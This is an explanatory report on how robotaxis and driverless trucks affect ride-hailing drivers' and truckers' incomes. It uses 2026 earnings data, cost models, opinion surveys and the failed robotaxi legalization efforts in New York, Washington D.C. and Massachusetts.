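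Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). If they were all as busy as today's cars and the market didn't grow, they would do the work of 80,000 part-time drivers, or about 31,000 full-time ones.

Human drivers will keep some kinds of work longer than others. Uber expects about 8,000 of the American cities it serves to remain unsuitable for robotaxis for the foreseeable future. Some passengers also need help getting into the car. Leah Kaplan, a researcher quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), said people easily forget what drivers provide besides driving.

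### What Atlanta's drivers report

Passengers in Atlanta have been able to get a Waymo through Uber's app since June 2025. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have since reported lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). Some drivers told reporters that their earnings had halved in a year (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half*). They also blamed the algorithms that set their pay.

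The union has no combined figures on its members' earnings. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for it at a city council meeting in August 2026, said that members share stories and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group, and that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could also play a part. Screenshots can prove that particular drivers had a bad month, but not what happened to the typical driver, because people whose income has collapsed are more likely to join the group and post. They also don't show what those drivers would have earned without Waymo. One driver told WSB-TV (2026) that their income had fallen 40 percent since 2020, but Waymo wasn't carrying passengers in Atlanta for most of that time.

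Robotaxis also seem to have given too few rides in Atlanta to explain such large losses across the city. Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles there by March 2026. At California's average of 6.3 miles per trip, including empty miles, that is about 860,000 rides, or an average of 21,000 a week since the service opened. About 270 full-time drivers could provide that many rides a week, in a metropolitan area of more than six million people. The weekly number will have been higher by March 2026, and drivers who work mainly inside Waymo's service area could have lost far more than average.

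But Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that the company's human drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money." He also told Fast Company that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in the two cities, partly to protect earnings. Both could be true, because fewer drivers would be sharing the work. The people who lost out would then be those who wanted to start driving and couldn't.

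### Comparing cities with and without robotaxis

The best available earnings data come from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their work across several platforms. Gridwise Analytics (2026) compared five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country. Drivers in those cities gave 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, while the national decline was 2.6 percent. In Los Angeles the decline was nearly 10 percent.

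The gap between the five cities and the country is 2.8 percentage points. A driver who makes $25 an hour and loses that share of trips makes about 69 cents an hour less, or $1,400 a year less if they drive full time. This is far smaller than the 30 to 40 percent loss that some Austin drivers described in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*.

Pay per trip rose in most of these cities in late 2025, which partly made up for the extra waiting, according to Quartz. The table compares Uber's account with Gridwise's figures. Gross pay includes bonuses but excludes tips, and base pay is the basic payment for rides.

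| City | Hourly earnings, according to Uber | Gross hourly pay, Gridwise | Hourly base pay, Gridwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Los Angeles | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Phoenix | Steady | Fell | No fall reported |
| Austin | Steady | No fall reported | Fell |
| Atlanta | Steady | No fall reported | No fall reported |

Uber attributes the difference between cities to its business model. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo competes with Uber through its own app, while in the other three cities robotaxis and human drivers share Uber's app. Uber argues that sharing an app lets the number of robotaxis grow more slowly and gives drivers time to adapt. But San Francisco and Los Angeles also have many more robotaxis than Austin or Atlanta, which could produce the same difference whoever runs the app.

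Uber has money at stake in this argument, with up to $10 billion in potential investments in driverless vehicles, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). It also sided with a union to try to slow its driverless rivals, according to Sellers' *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (2026). Uber's admission that drivers' earnings fell in two of its largest markets is more convincing than its claim that they held steady elsewhere, for which it published no figures.

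Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the two years to the second quarter of 2026. In San Francisco, the median price passengers paid stayed at $16.95, while the median fee that Uber or Lyft kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. Drivers there earned 16 percent more per quarter. Across the five cities studied, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while a separate category of incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

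One explanation is that Uber and Lyft are giving up part of their own income to keep drivers while they compete with Waymo. They might not do so for long, especially once they have more robotaxis of their own.

Average earnings can also rise when low earners leave. Suppose 30 drivers make $2,000 a quarter and another 30 make $8,000, for an average of $5,000. If ten of the first group quit, the average rises 12 percent, to $5,600, even though no driver is earning more. As Tidmarsh reported, drivers' overall pay has fallen in Los Angeles but not in San Francisco.

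Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. A more convincing study would follow the same drivers, including those who quit, before and after Waymo arrived and compare them with similar drivers just outside the service area. Uber and Lyft have the trip records needed for this, and Uber has said it will support independent research in individual cities.

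Khosrowshahi also told investors that demand for Uber rides was growing in cities with robotaxis, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026). This growth is good for Uber, which takes a commission on robotaxi rides too, but it helps drivers only if enough of the new rides go to them.

### Drivers' incomes and car loans

Most people who work through Uber do so part time. Worldwide, 61 percent of its drivers and couriers use the app for less than 20 hours a week, and 85 percent for less than 40. But full-time drivers do much of the work and have the most to lose from driverless vehicles. For example, if six drivers work ten hours a week and four work 40, the four full-time drivers do 73 percent of the driving.

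The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich studied New York's app drivers in 2018, before the city set a minimum pay rate. About 60 percent of them drove full time, and about 80 percent had acquired their car to drive for a living. Their median pay after expenses was $14.25 an hour, or $28,500 for 2,000 hours. New York requires a special license, so its drivers are more committed to the job than those in most American cities.

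Car costs increase the percentage of income a driver loses when takings fall. A driver who takes in $1,000 a week and spends $400 on the car keeps $600. If takings fall by 10 percent and the costs stay the same, the driver keeps $500, which is 17 percent less. Gridwise's figures measure pay before these costs, so they understate the percentage that drivers lose.

A car loan also makes it harder to quit. A driver with poor credit who borrows $30,000 at 14 percent over six years pays about $618 a month. After two years the driver still owes $22,600, but the car may have covered 80,000 miles. If it sells for $16,000, the driver has to find $6,600 to pay off the loan. Many will drive longer hours instead, which leaves even fewer trips for other drivers.

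Quartz compares these drivers with New York's taxi owners, who borrowed to buy medallions, the permits that a yellow taxi needs. The price of a medallion passed $1 million before Uber helped bring it down, and many owners then owed far more than their medallions were worth. A ride-hailing driver's debt is much smaller, and the driver can still use the car for deliveries or family trips.

Drivers may also have time to repay their vehicle loans before robotaxis take much of their work. S&P Global expects robotaxis to provide about 10 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers by around 2041. Someone who takes out a six-year loan in December 2026 would finish paying in 2032. But the forecasts are national, and a driver in San Francisco would be unwise to rely on them.

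### Truckers with one truck

More than 90 percent of American trucking companies have ten trucks or fewer, according to the American Trucking Associations. Large fleets still haul much of the freight, and they are getting driverless trucks first.

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. It later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Kodiak's driverless trucks have carried sand for an energy company in the oil fields of West Texas. Long highway trips in dry weather and trips on private industrial roads are among the easiest to automate first.

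Customers generally pay for the driving software as they use it. Kodiak charges by the mile or by the truck. Aurora began by operating trucks itself and hauling freight for customers. It plans to have trucking companies buy their own trucks equipped with its system and pay it a fee per mile. The developers negotiate these deals mostly with large carriers and shippers. An owner-operator can't buy such a truck from an ordinary dealer and start work right away.

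#### Whose wages does the truck save?

Large carriers spent about $1 a mile on drivers' wages and benefits in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. If driving software costs less than that, the carrier keeps the difference. An owner-operator who stops driving doesn't gain in the same way, because the driver's pay they save is their own income.

Suppose an owner-operator drives 80,000 miles a year and charges $2.20 a mile. Fuel, tires and repairs cost 90 cents a mile, and truck payments, insurance and permits cost $40,000 a year. The table compares this with a driverless truck, assuming a software fee of 75 cents a mile and another $20,000 a year for the self-driving equipment and extra insurance. That $20,000 becomes $35,000 if the truck drives twice as far, because it wears out sooner.

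| | Miles per year | Revenue | Truck costs | Software | Left for the owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Owner drives | 80,000 | $176,000 | $112,000 | $0 | $64,000 |
| Driverless, same distance | 80,000 | $176,000 | $132,000 | $60,000 | −$16,000 |
| Driverless, twice the distance | 160,000 | $352,000 | $219,000 | $120,000 | $13,000 |

The owner loses money unless the truck drives much farther than a person could. Federal rules limit a trucker to 11 hours of driving in a shift, but software can drive for longer. Even if the truck covered twice the distance, the owner would have to earn $51,000 in another job to be as well off as before, or the software fee would have to fall to 43 cents a mile.

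On the same assumptions, a fleet that replaced two ordinary trucks and their paid drivers with one driverless truck would save $45,000 a year. A family firm with five trucks and four employees could also save money this way, so the savings depend more on the number of paid drivers than on company size.

Owner-operators who keep driving would also lose income if competition from driverless fleets pushed down freight rates. A 10 percent drop in rates would cut the earnings of the owner in the example by 28 percent, from $64,000 to $46,400. The truck would probably lose value at the same time, because other owners would be trying to sell theirs.

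#### Ways to share the gain

An owner-operator could keep driving one truck and lease a second, driverless one. Based on the figures above, the second truck would add $13,000 a year to the owner's $64,000. In 2024, Aurora and Uber Freight, which matches loads with trucking companies, announced a program to set aside more than a billion driverless miles by 2030 for carriers in Uber Freight's network, including small ones. The program could give a small firm both the software and a supply of loads.

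The first obstacle for owner-operators would be getting credit, because lenders have little resale history for driverless trucks, and a truck may be worth much less if its software subscription doesn't pass to the next buyer. Many owner-operators also buy used trucks, so they would have to wait for fleets to sell theirs or for someone to offer a conversion kit like the $30,000 one once suggested for Otto's system. Insurers can judge a fleet by its record over millions of miles, but they would have much less data on a single truck.

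A breakdown would also hurt a small firm more. A fleet of 200 trucks loses half a percent of its capacity while one is out of service, but an owner with one truck loses all of it. A driverless truck also needs someone to inspect it before a trip and to reach it if it stops at the side of the road. A fleet with terminals along the route can spread that cost over hundreds of trucks.

Local haulage may be more realistic. A driverless truck could take a trailer along the highway to a terminal, and a human driver would deliver it from there to a warehouse in the city. The driver would avoid nights away from home and could use an ordinary truck.

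An owner-operator who is paid $150 for each 40-mile local round trip and makes four a day for 240 days keeps about $69,000 after the truck costs assumed above. If warehouse delays cut that to three trips a day, the owner-operator keeps $42,000. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who has worked as a trucker, estimated in 2018 that driverless trucks could eliminate up to 294,000 long-distance jobs. He warned that the new local jobs could resemble port trucking, where many drivers are contractors who pay for their own trucks and earn little.

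### Compensation and retraining

The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for grants and job training for displaced drivers. At 21,000 rides a week, the fee would raise about $550,000 to $1.1 million a year. That could pay for a few hundred training courses, but it wouldn't replace many drivers' incomes.

Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. Uber estimates that one robotaxi does the work of four drivers, so Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars does the work of 16,000. Split among that many drivers, the fund would provide $1,250 each, less than two average monthly car loan payments. If the fleet grew to 20,000 cars, the same fund would provide $250 per driver.

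Some former Lyft drivers have found work cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*), but there are unlikely to be enough of these jobs for all the drivers who lose work. Even with one worker for every four cars, a fleet of 20,000 robotaxis would need 5,000 workers while doing the work of 31,000 full-time drivers. Uber also expects only a minority of affected drivers to find new jobs in maintenance and remote operations.

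Waymo is funding 28 scholarships for students and working technicians at technical and community colleges, according to its *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (2026). To get one, a displaced driver would first have to enroll in a course, which is difficult for someone with a car loan and no savings. Self-employed drivers generally can't claim ordinary unemployment benefits, although Congress temporarily extended benefits to them during the pandemic.

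Governments have compensated taxi owners on a much larger scale. In 2021, New York City agreed with the taxi drivers' union and the largest medallion lender to cut eligible owners' loans to $200,000. Some owners had owed more than $500,000. The city paid $30,000 of each reduced loan and guaranteed the rest, which limited monthly payments to $1,122.

The Australian state of Victoria paid owners A$100,000 for their first taxi license and A$50,000 each for up to three more when it opened the market to ride-hailing. It introduced a charge of A$1 on each taxi and ride-hailing trip to help cover the cost. A 2016 law in the US state of Massachusetts charged ride-hailing companies 20 cents a trip and set aside 5 cents of it to help the taxi industry.

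These programs mostly helped people who had bought a government permit. Ride-hailing drivers and truckers have bought ordinary vehicles, so they have a weaker claim that the state changed the terms of their investment.

Governments could instead require higher pay for the human drivers who remain, but Uber warns that this would give robotaxi companies more reason to replace them. Uber has a financial interest in keeping driver pay low, but evidence from delivery work also supports some caution about raising it by law. NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* found that Seattle's 2024 minimum pay law doubled delivery drivers' base pay per task, but tips fell and drivers had fewer tasks, so their monthly earnings didn't rise.

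A compensation fund for drivers would at least have good records. Uber and Lyft record how many trips each driver completes, and most long-distance truckers have electronic logs. A city could use the trip records to pay someone who drove full time for five years more than someone who drove on a few weekends, and to pay drivers who had already quit.

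## How political support depends on who benefits

Ride-hailing drivers can lose their livelihoods to robotaxis, and in some places they have a union or association that can organize opposition. In 2026, opposition from drivers and organized labor helped stop robotaxi proposals in New York, Washington, D.C., and Massachusetts. Most people who might have used the service had never tried it and had no organization to represent them.

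### The political argument

Robotaxis first benefit the companies that run them and a small group of riders, who so far have been richer than average. Drivers bear the losses, and they know what they stand to lose. Safer streets help everyone, but each person's risk drops only slightly, and nobody can identify the crashes that were prevented. Most voters neither profit from robotaxis nor ride in them, and they don't notice the safety benefit, so they may see little reason to permit the technology or spend public money on it.

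The economist Mancur Olson made a general version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each gain a little, even when the large group gains more in total.

For example, a city of 700,000 people might allow 200 robotaxis. If they were as busy as Waymo's cars are now, they would drive about 8.2 million miles a year. If human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxis had 82 percent fewer, the city would have about 27 fewer injury crashes a year, or one for every 26,000 residents. The same cars would do the work of about 310 full-time drivers. Every driver in the city would see the robotaxis arrive, but the people who avoided a crash would not know they had.

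If political support for driverless vehicles depends on who benefits, it should rise with income, because richer people ride more, and should be much higher among people who have ridden in one. Drivers' organizations would probably lead the opposition, and support would probably grow when more people share in the gains.

All of this assumes that people judge robotaxis mainly by what they personally gain or lose. Some voters may instead think of a blind relative who could travel alone, or of a neighbor who drives for Uber. Others may not trust a car without a driver.

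### How comfortable people are with riding

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43 percent who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Sixteen percent said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent extremely or very comfortable.

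The prediction about experience fits the evidence well. The table compares Pew's results with those of the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which Batur and Pendyala carried out in February and March.

| | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely or very comfortable riding (Pew) | 40% | 5% |
| Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone (Transportation Heartbeat) | 72% | 21% |

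So few Americans have ridden in a driverless vehicle that they hardly affect the national figures. In Pew's survey, 7% of Americans feel very comfortable with the idea, and only about 2 of those 7 percentage points are people who have taken a ride.

The evidence for the prediction about income is weaker. Pew found that few people at any household income level would be comfortable. Batur and Pendyala found that comfort rises with income, but also that people with graduate degrees were about three times as likely to be comfortable as people with a high school education or less. Richer people may be slightly more favorable, but most of them are uncomfortable too.

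Discomfort with driverless cars is also common in places without robotaxis, where the rich cannot have benefited more from them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyzed surveys from 29 countries in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, when the surveys were conducted, most of those countries had no robotaxis. Even so, 57 percent of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about six in ten worried that AI would take over many jobs. Americans were more concerned than average about both. The country people lived in explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in their attitudes.

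Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses were Britons' greatest fear. Relatively few Britons drive for a living, so many of them must be worried about other people's jobs. This weakens the simple version of the argument, in which only drivers care about drivers' losses.

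### Comfort and support for legalization

People can enjoy riding in robotaxis and still want the law to keep them out of their city. Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner and a leading skeptic of the technology, took about a dozen Waymo rides and "felt completely safe," according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. He expects the cars to become clearly safer than human drivers, but he worries that ten companies might flood New York's streets, as Uber did, and that not all of their cars would drive as carefully as Waymo's.

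The reverse is also possible. Someone who would never get into a robotaxi may be happy for other people to use one. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about driverless cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Pew's question about comfort can't show how such people would vote.

In a vote on legalization, people's comfort around driverless cars may matter more than their comfort riding in them, since everyone in the city has to share the road. Batur and Pendyala found that 22 percent of Americans would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car, and 24.5 percent would feel comfortable driving alongside one. These figures are almost as low as the ones for riding in a driverless car.

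Batur and Pendyala asked more directly about policy, and only about one in five Americans supported public investment in infrastructure for driverless vehicles. Riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to support it, which implies support of about 53 percent among riders and 18 percent among non-riders. These answers still don't measure support for legalization, because a voter might want robotaxis to be legal but expect the companies to pay for everything.

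Three in four Americans, riders and non-riders alike, think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. The same share want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, which a passenger couldn't do in a car without a steering wheel. People who want a say might vote for or against robotaxis, but wanting one suggests they would resent a company or state that put robotaxis on their streets without asking.

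### Does riding change people's minds?

People choose whether to ride in robotaxis, and many of those who have done so probably liked the technology before they tried it. Supporters therefore can't assume from these surveys that riding makes people supportive, or that support will spread as the service expands.

The gap in support between riders and non-riders could exist even if no ride changed anyone's mind. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are technology enthusiasts. Of the enthusiasts, 80 percent support public investment and 40 percent have taken a ride. Of the other 900, 13 percent support investment and 3 percent have taken a ride.

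| | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enthusiasts | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 27 | 873 |
| Share who support public investment | 53% | 17% |

These results almost exactly match those of the national survey. In both, about 7 percent of people have ridden in a driverless vehicle, and riders are three times as likely as non-riders to support investment. Yet giving everyone in this town a free ride would not win any supporters.

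Even if riding caused the whole difference in support for public investment, from 18 percent among non-riders to 53 percent among riders, about 93 percent of American adults would need to have taken a ride before half of them supported it. Doubling the share of riders from 7 to 14 percent would raise national support by only about 2.5 percentage points.

Researchers could get better evidence by surveying the same people before and after a service opens in their city, or by giving free rides to people chosen at random. A survey experiment could test the political argument more directly. Researchers might tell one random group that robotaxis would charge $4 and serve every neighborhood, and another that robotaxis would charge $20 and stay downtown. Some people in each group would also read that 300 local drivers would lose their jobs. Differences in support would show how much people care about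 who gains and who loses.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) ran a similar experiment on factory layoffs in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*. They described layoffs to survey respondents and varied the cause, such as new technology, bad management or a move abroad. Reading about layoffs sharply increased support for government action, mostly in the form of trade protection. Bad management was the only cause that made people want more compensation for the workers. If people react to robotaxis the same way, sympathy for drivers may lead them to favor a ban more than a compensation fund.

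### New York's withdrawn proposal

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed a state budget that would have let cities and towns outside New York City opt into robotaxi pilot programs. Each participating company would have paid a $1 million fee. Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19, before either house of the legislature had published its response to the budget (Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026)). Her office confirmed the decision to Bloomberg and blamed a lack of support among legislators and others (*New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026)).

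Labor unions, street safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild had been skeptical of the plan. The guild's president, Brendan Sexton, called driverless cars a threat to New Yorkers' safety and livelihoods. The guild has Uber's financial support and wants the state to ban robotaxis. Two Bronx legislators, Karines Reyes and Luis Sepulveda, introduced a bill that would ban them.

Business groups, disability advocates and the chair of the State Senate's transportation committee took the other side. Kevin Schwab of CenterState CEO, a business group in central New York, argued that Waymo could fill gaps in spread-out areas with little public transport. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York said that human drivers sometimes turn away blind passengers with service dogs.

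Both sides also argued about safety. In July, Schwartz's research team at Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo pointed out serious errors, and the team retracted the report. Nessen reports that the corrected version found Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles, and 87 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Waymo has never carried passengers without a driver in New York, so the comparison depends on its record in other cities, where the streets and weather differ.

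The objection about work remained after the figures were corrected. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that robotaxis threaten "the idea of this job at all." A city that accepted all the safety research would still have to decide what happens to its drivers.

Waymo spent about $1.1 million lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million, mostly to promote changes to car insurance law, and got most of what they wanted. This is only weak evidence that Waymo lost because it spent less. The figures run to the end of June, but Hochul dropped the robotaxi plan in February. It may also have been easier to win support for insurance changes that promised lower bills.

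Waymo has since tried to build a broader coalition. In September, the advocacy group A Better Road Forward began campaigning for driverless cars in New York. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo confirmed it funds and advises the group. The group's advisers include Rev. Mark Blue of the Buffalo NAACP, a civil rights organization, and Christine Quinn, who runs a nonprofit for homeless families. They may believe that robotaxis would help the people they serve, but the campaign isn't evidence that those people want the service, because a robotaxi company pays for it.

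No company has permission to run driverless cars in New York State. Waymo's test of eight cars with human drivers in New York City ended on March 31, when its permit expired. As of late April, Mayor Zohran Mamdani had shown no eagerness to revive the test, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*.

### Washington's attempt to share the gains

Washington, D.C., came closer to a compromise. On May 1, 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, introduced a bill that would have allowed driverless rides while trying to address most of the objections. The bill, the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), would have let each company run up to 200 cars at first and taxed it 15 cents for every mile they drove. After administrative costs, half of the revenue would have gone to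 public transport and half to education and training for ride-hailing drivers.

Allen also wanted to require companies to plan for fair access in all eight wards, with similar waits in Shaw, near the center, and Congress Heights, a poorer neighborhood in the southeast (FOX 5 DC's *DC bill would allow self-driving rideshare vehicles like Waymo*). The requirement was a response to fears that the cars would stay in busy, high-income areas, according to UrbanTurf's *DC Councilmember Proposes Bill for Self-Driving Rideshare Services in The City*.

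#### Who argued what

More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing on D.C.'s autonomous vehicle bill on July 13, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). Rogers writes for a policy group that favors driverless vehicles. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reported that supporters came mainly from the industry, business groups and community groups. Most opponents were unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy organizations, who worried about safety and the jobs of the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers.

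The 200 cars allowed to each company would have done the work of about 310 full-time drivers. Four companies each running 200 cars would have replaced the equivalent of about 1,240 full-time drivers, far fewer than 35,000. But drivers had good reason to consider the longer term, because the city could have let companies expand from 2028.

Uber also opposed Washington, DC's robo-taxi bill, arguing that it could give Waymo a de facto monopoly (AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*). Uber relies on human drivers and can expect to lose business when Waymo opens its own service. In both New York and Washington, a large company or its allies sided with the drivers, so companies are not the single group of winners described in the political argument.

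The prospect of Waymo also divided the city's disability advocates, according to NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* Claire Stanley, who works for the American Council of the Blind, said some drivers refuse to take her when they arrive and see her guide dog, and she described feeling free in a driverless car. A blind person who can walk to the curb may gain a lot from a robotaxi that a wheelchair user can't board.

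The Washington Area Bicyclist Association praised the bill's caution, including its attention to miles driven without passengers and to access across the city (WABA (2026)). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors driverless vehicles, argued that this caution would make the service worse in poor neighborhoods. It estimated in its *Testimony* (2026) that with 200 cars per company, passengers would wait more than 30 minutes on average, and probably longer in Wards 7 and 8, the city's poorest. If two companies each had 600 cars, the average wait would fall to about 15 minutes.

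Rogers's group built the modeling tool that produced that estimate. Still, the basic conflict is real, because a small fleet protects drivers but can't provide short waits everywhere.

#### Waymo's appeal to underserved communities

Waymo made its case in *The Washington Informer*, a Black-owned weekly newspaper, which published *Navigating the Future* (2026) under the company's byline on June 15. The article promised safer, more equitable and more sustainable transport, and is best read as promotional material.

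Two weeks later, the paper covered an event it had held jointly with Waymo. The published summary of *Waymo, The Informer Conduct Conversation About Autonomous Vehicles* (Collins, 2026) credited the technology with creating job opportunities and helping underserved communities. A staff reporter wrote the article, but because the newspaper had co-hosted the event, this wasn't independent coverage either. Waymo had no commercial driverless service in Washington at the time, and the benefits to the city's poorer neighborhoods were still a forecast.

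#### How the bill failed

The jobs argument grew stronger in October, when Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, wrote that Washington faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" (Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*).

According to Rogers, Allen offered ride-hailing drivers more in a revised bill dated November 9, which would have given them the right to organize and bargain collectively. Independent contractors generally lack that right under federal law. The bill kept the limit of 200 cars per company, set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible vehicles and would have let the city limit how many cars each remote worker could supervise.

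Three days later, the committee voted the bill down (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Council members and activists were still debating job losses and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Companies can still test cars in the city with a human operator on board, but they can't sell driverless rides.

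### A drivers' union in Massachusetts

Boston's access to robotaxis depends largely on state law. Early in 2026, Governor Maura Healey's administration planned to legalize driverless ride-hailing through the Mass Wins Act, a bill meant to attract investment. Drawing on reporting by *The Boston Globe*, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the administration dropped that part of the bill in the spring, after state economic development secretary Eric Paley met labor leaders.

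Those leaders included representatives of the App Drivers Union, which speaks for more than 70,000 gig workers. In a 2024 referendum, Massachusetts voters had given ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize. Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, told the *Globe* that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc." Paley said only that it was essential to hear from labor, employers and communities and that the conversations would continue.

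As in New York, the administration backed down before legislators voted, so there is no record of how many would have supported the plan. The case also suggests that Allen's offer of the right to organize, which might have persuaded Washington's drivers to accept robotaxis, could also have given them the means to block the next expansion.

### Why robotaxis are legal elsewhere

New York, Washington and Massachusetts give a one-sided picture because unions are unusually influential there. About one in five workers in New York State belongs to a union, compared with roughly one in twenty in Texas. The Texas legislature allowed driverless cars statewide in 2017 and stopped cities from regulating them. Arizona's governor issued an executive order in 2015 that opened the state's roads to testing.

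In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. The decision did not require the support of most local residents. Companies can therefore start without broad support where state officials welcome them and opponents are weak. They need it more where organized opponents can turn a public that is mostly uncomfortable with driverless vehicles against them.

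As in San Francisco, a city can have thousands of regular riders before anyone knows how most residents would vote. Once people depend on a service, politicians may find it harder to take away. Those riders would then become an organized interest group, although they would still be wealthier than average unless fares fell.

### How the fees would work

Washington's bill combined a permit fee with a tax on miles, which is one way a city might try to spread the gains. A company would have paid $1 million to apply and $5 million for its first three-year permit. A human-driven service pays $5,500 in application fees, according to *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley. Sidley found it unclear whether robotaxi companies would also have to pay the city's existing 6 percent tax on ride-hailing revenue.

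The table spreads these charges over the rides that 200 cars would give in three years if they were as busy as Waymo's are now. It uses Waymo's average Bay Area fare of $19.69 and its average of 6.3 miles per trip, including empty miles.

| Charge | Cost per ride |
|---|---:|
| Application and permit fees ($6 million) | $1.54 |
| Mileage tax (15 cents a mile) | $0.95 |
| Existing revenue tax, if it applied (6 percent) | $1.18 |
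| Total | $3.67 |

The permit fee would probably have cost more per ride than this at first, because the bill did not allow paid rides until 2028. A company would owe the same $6 million whether it gave a thousand rides or a million, so raising fares wouldn't reduce the fee. If the company was already charging whatever earned it the most, the fee would come out of its profits. Passengers could still pay indirectly, because a high fixed fee keeps out smaller companies that might have charged less. Uber's complaint about a monopoly therefore has some merit.

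The mileage tax, by contrast, adds to the cost of every driverless trip. It would not apply to human-driven rides, so a company that raised its fares to cover the tax would lose passengers to Uber. The company would probably absorb part of the tax instead. A blind passenger whom human drivers often refuse has less choice and would probably pay the higher fare.

A tax on miles also gives companies a reason to reduce empty driving. About 44 cents of the 95 cents would come from miles without a passenger, and a company that cut one empty mile per trip would save 15 cents a ride. Business and community groups at the July hearing wanted a flat fee per trip instead. A flat fee would be easier to predict, but companies would save nothing by cutting empty miles, and the fee would take a larger share of the fare on short, cheap trips.

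The Institute for Progress wanted the city to charge human-driven and driverless rides the same tax per mile. It argued that taxing only robotaxis would penalize a safer technology, and noted that the city's gasoline tax is about 1.4 cents a mile. Since an Uber car takes up as much road as a Waymo, taxing both equally makes sense if the goal is to reduce traffic. But passengers could no longer avoid the tax by choosing a human driver, so more of it would fall on them, including low-income people who use Uber now. The tax might also reduce the number of trips Uber drivers get, even though the fund it pays for is meant to help them.

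### How much money there would be to share

A company with 200 cars would pay about $1.2 million a year in mileage tax. Including the permit fee, averaged over three years, it would pay the city about $3.2 million a year. If administration cost nothing, that would leave $1.6 million each for drivers and transit.

The region's transit agency spends more than $2 billion a year on operations, so $1.6 million would be less than 0.1% of its operating spending. The drivers' share would come to $46 each if it were split among 35,000 gig workers. If the city could identify the equivalent of 310 full-time drivers who had lost their work, it could give them about $5,200 each per year.

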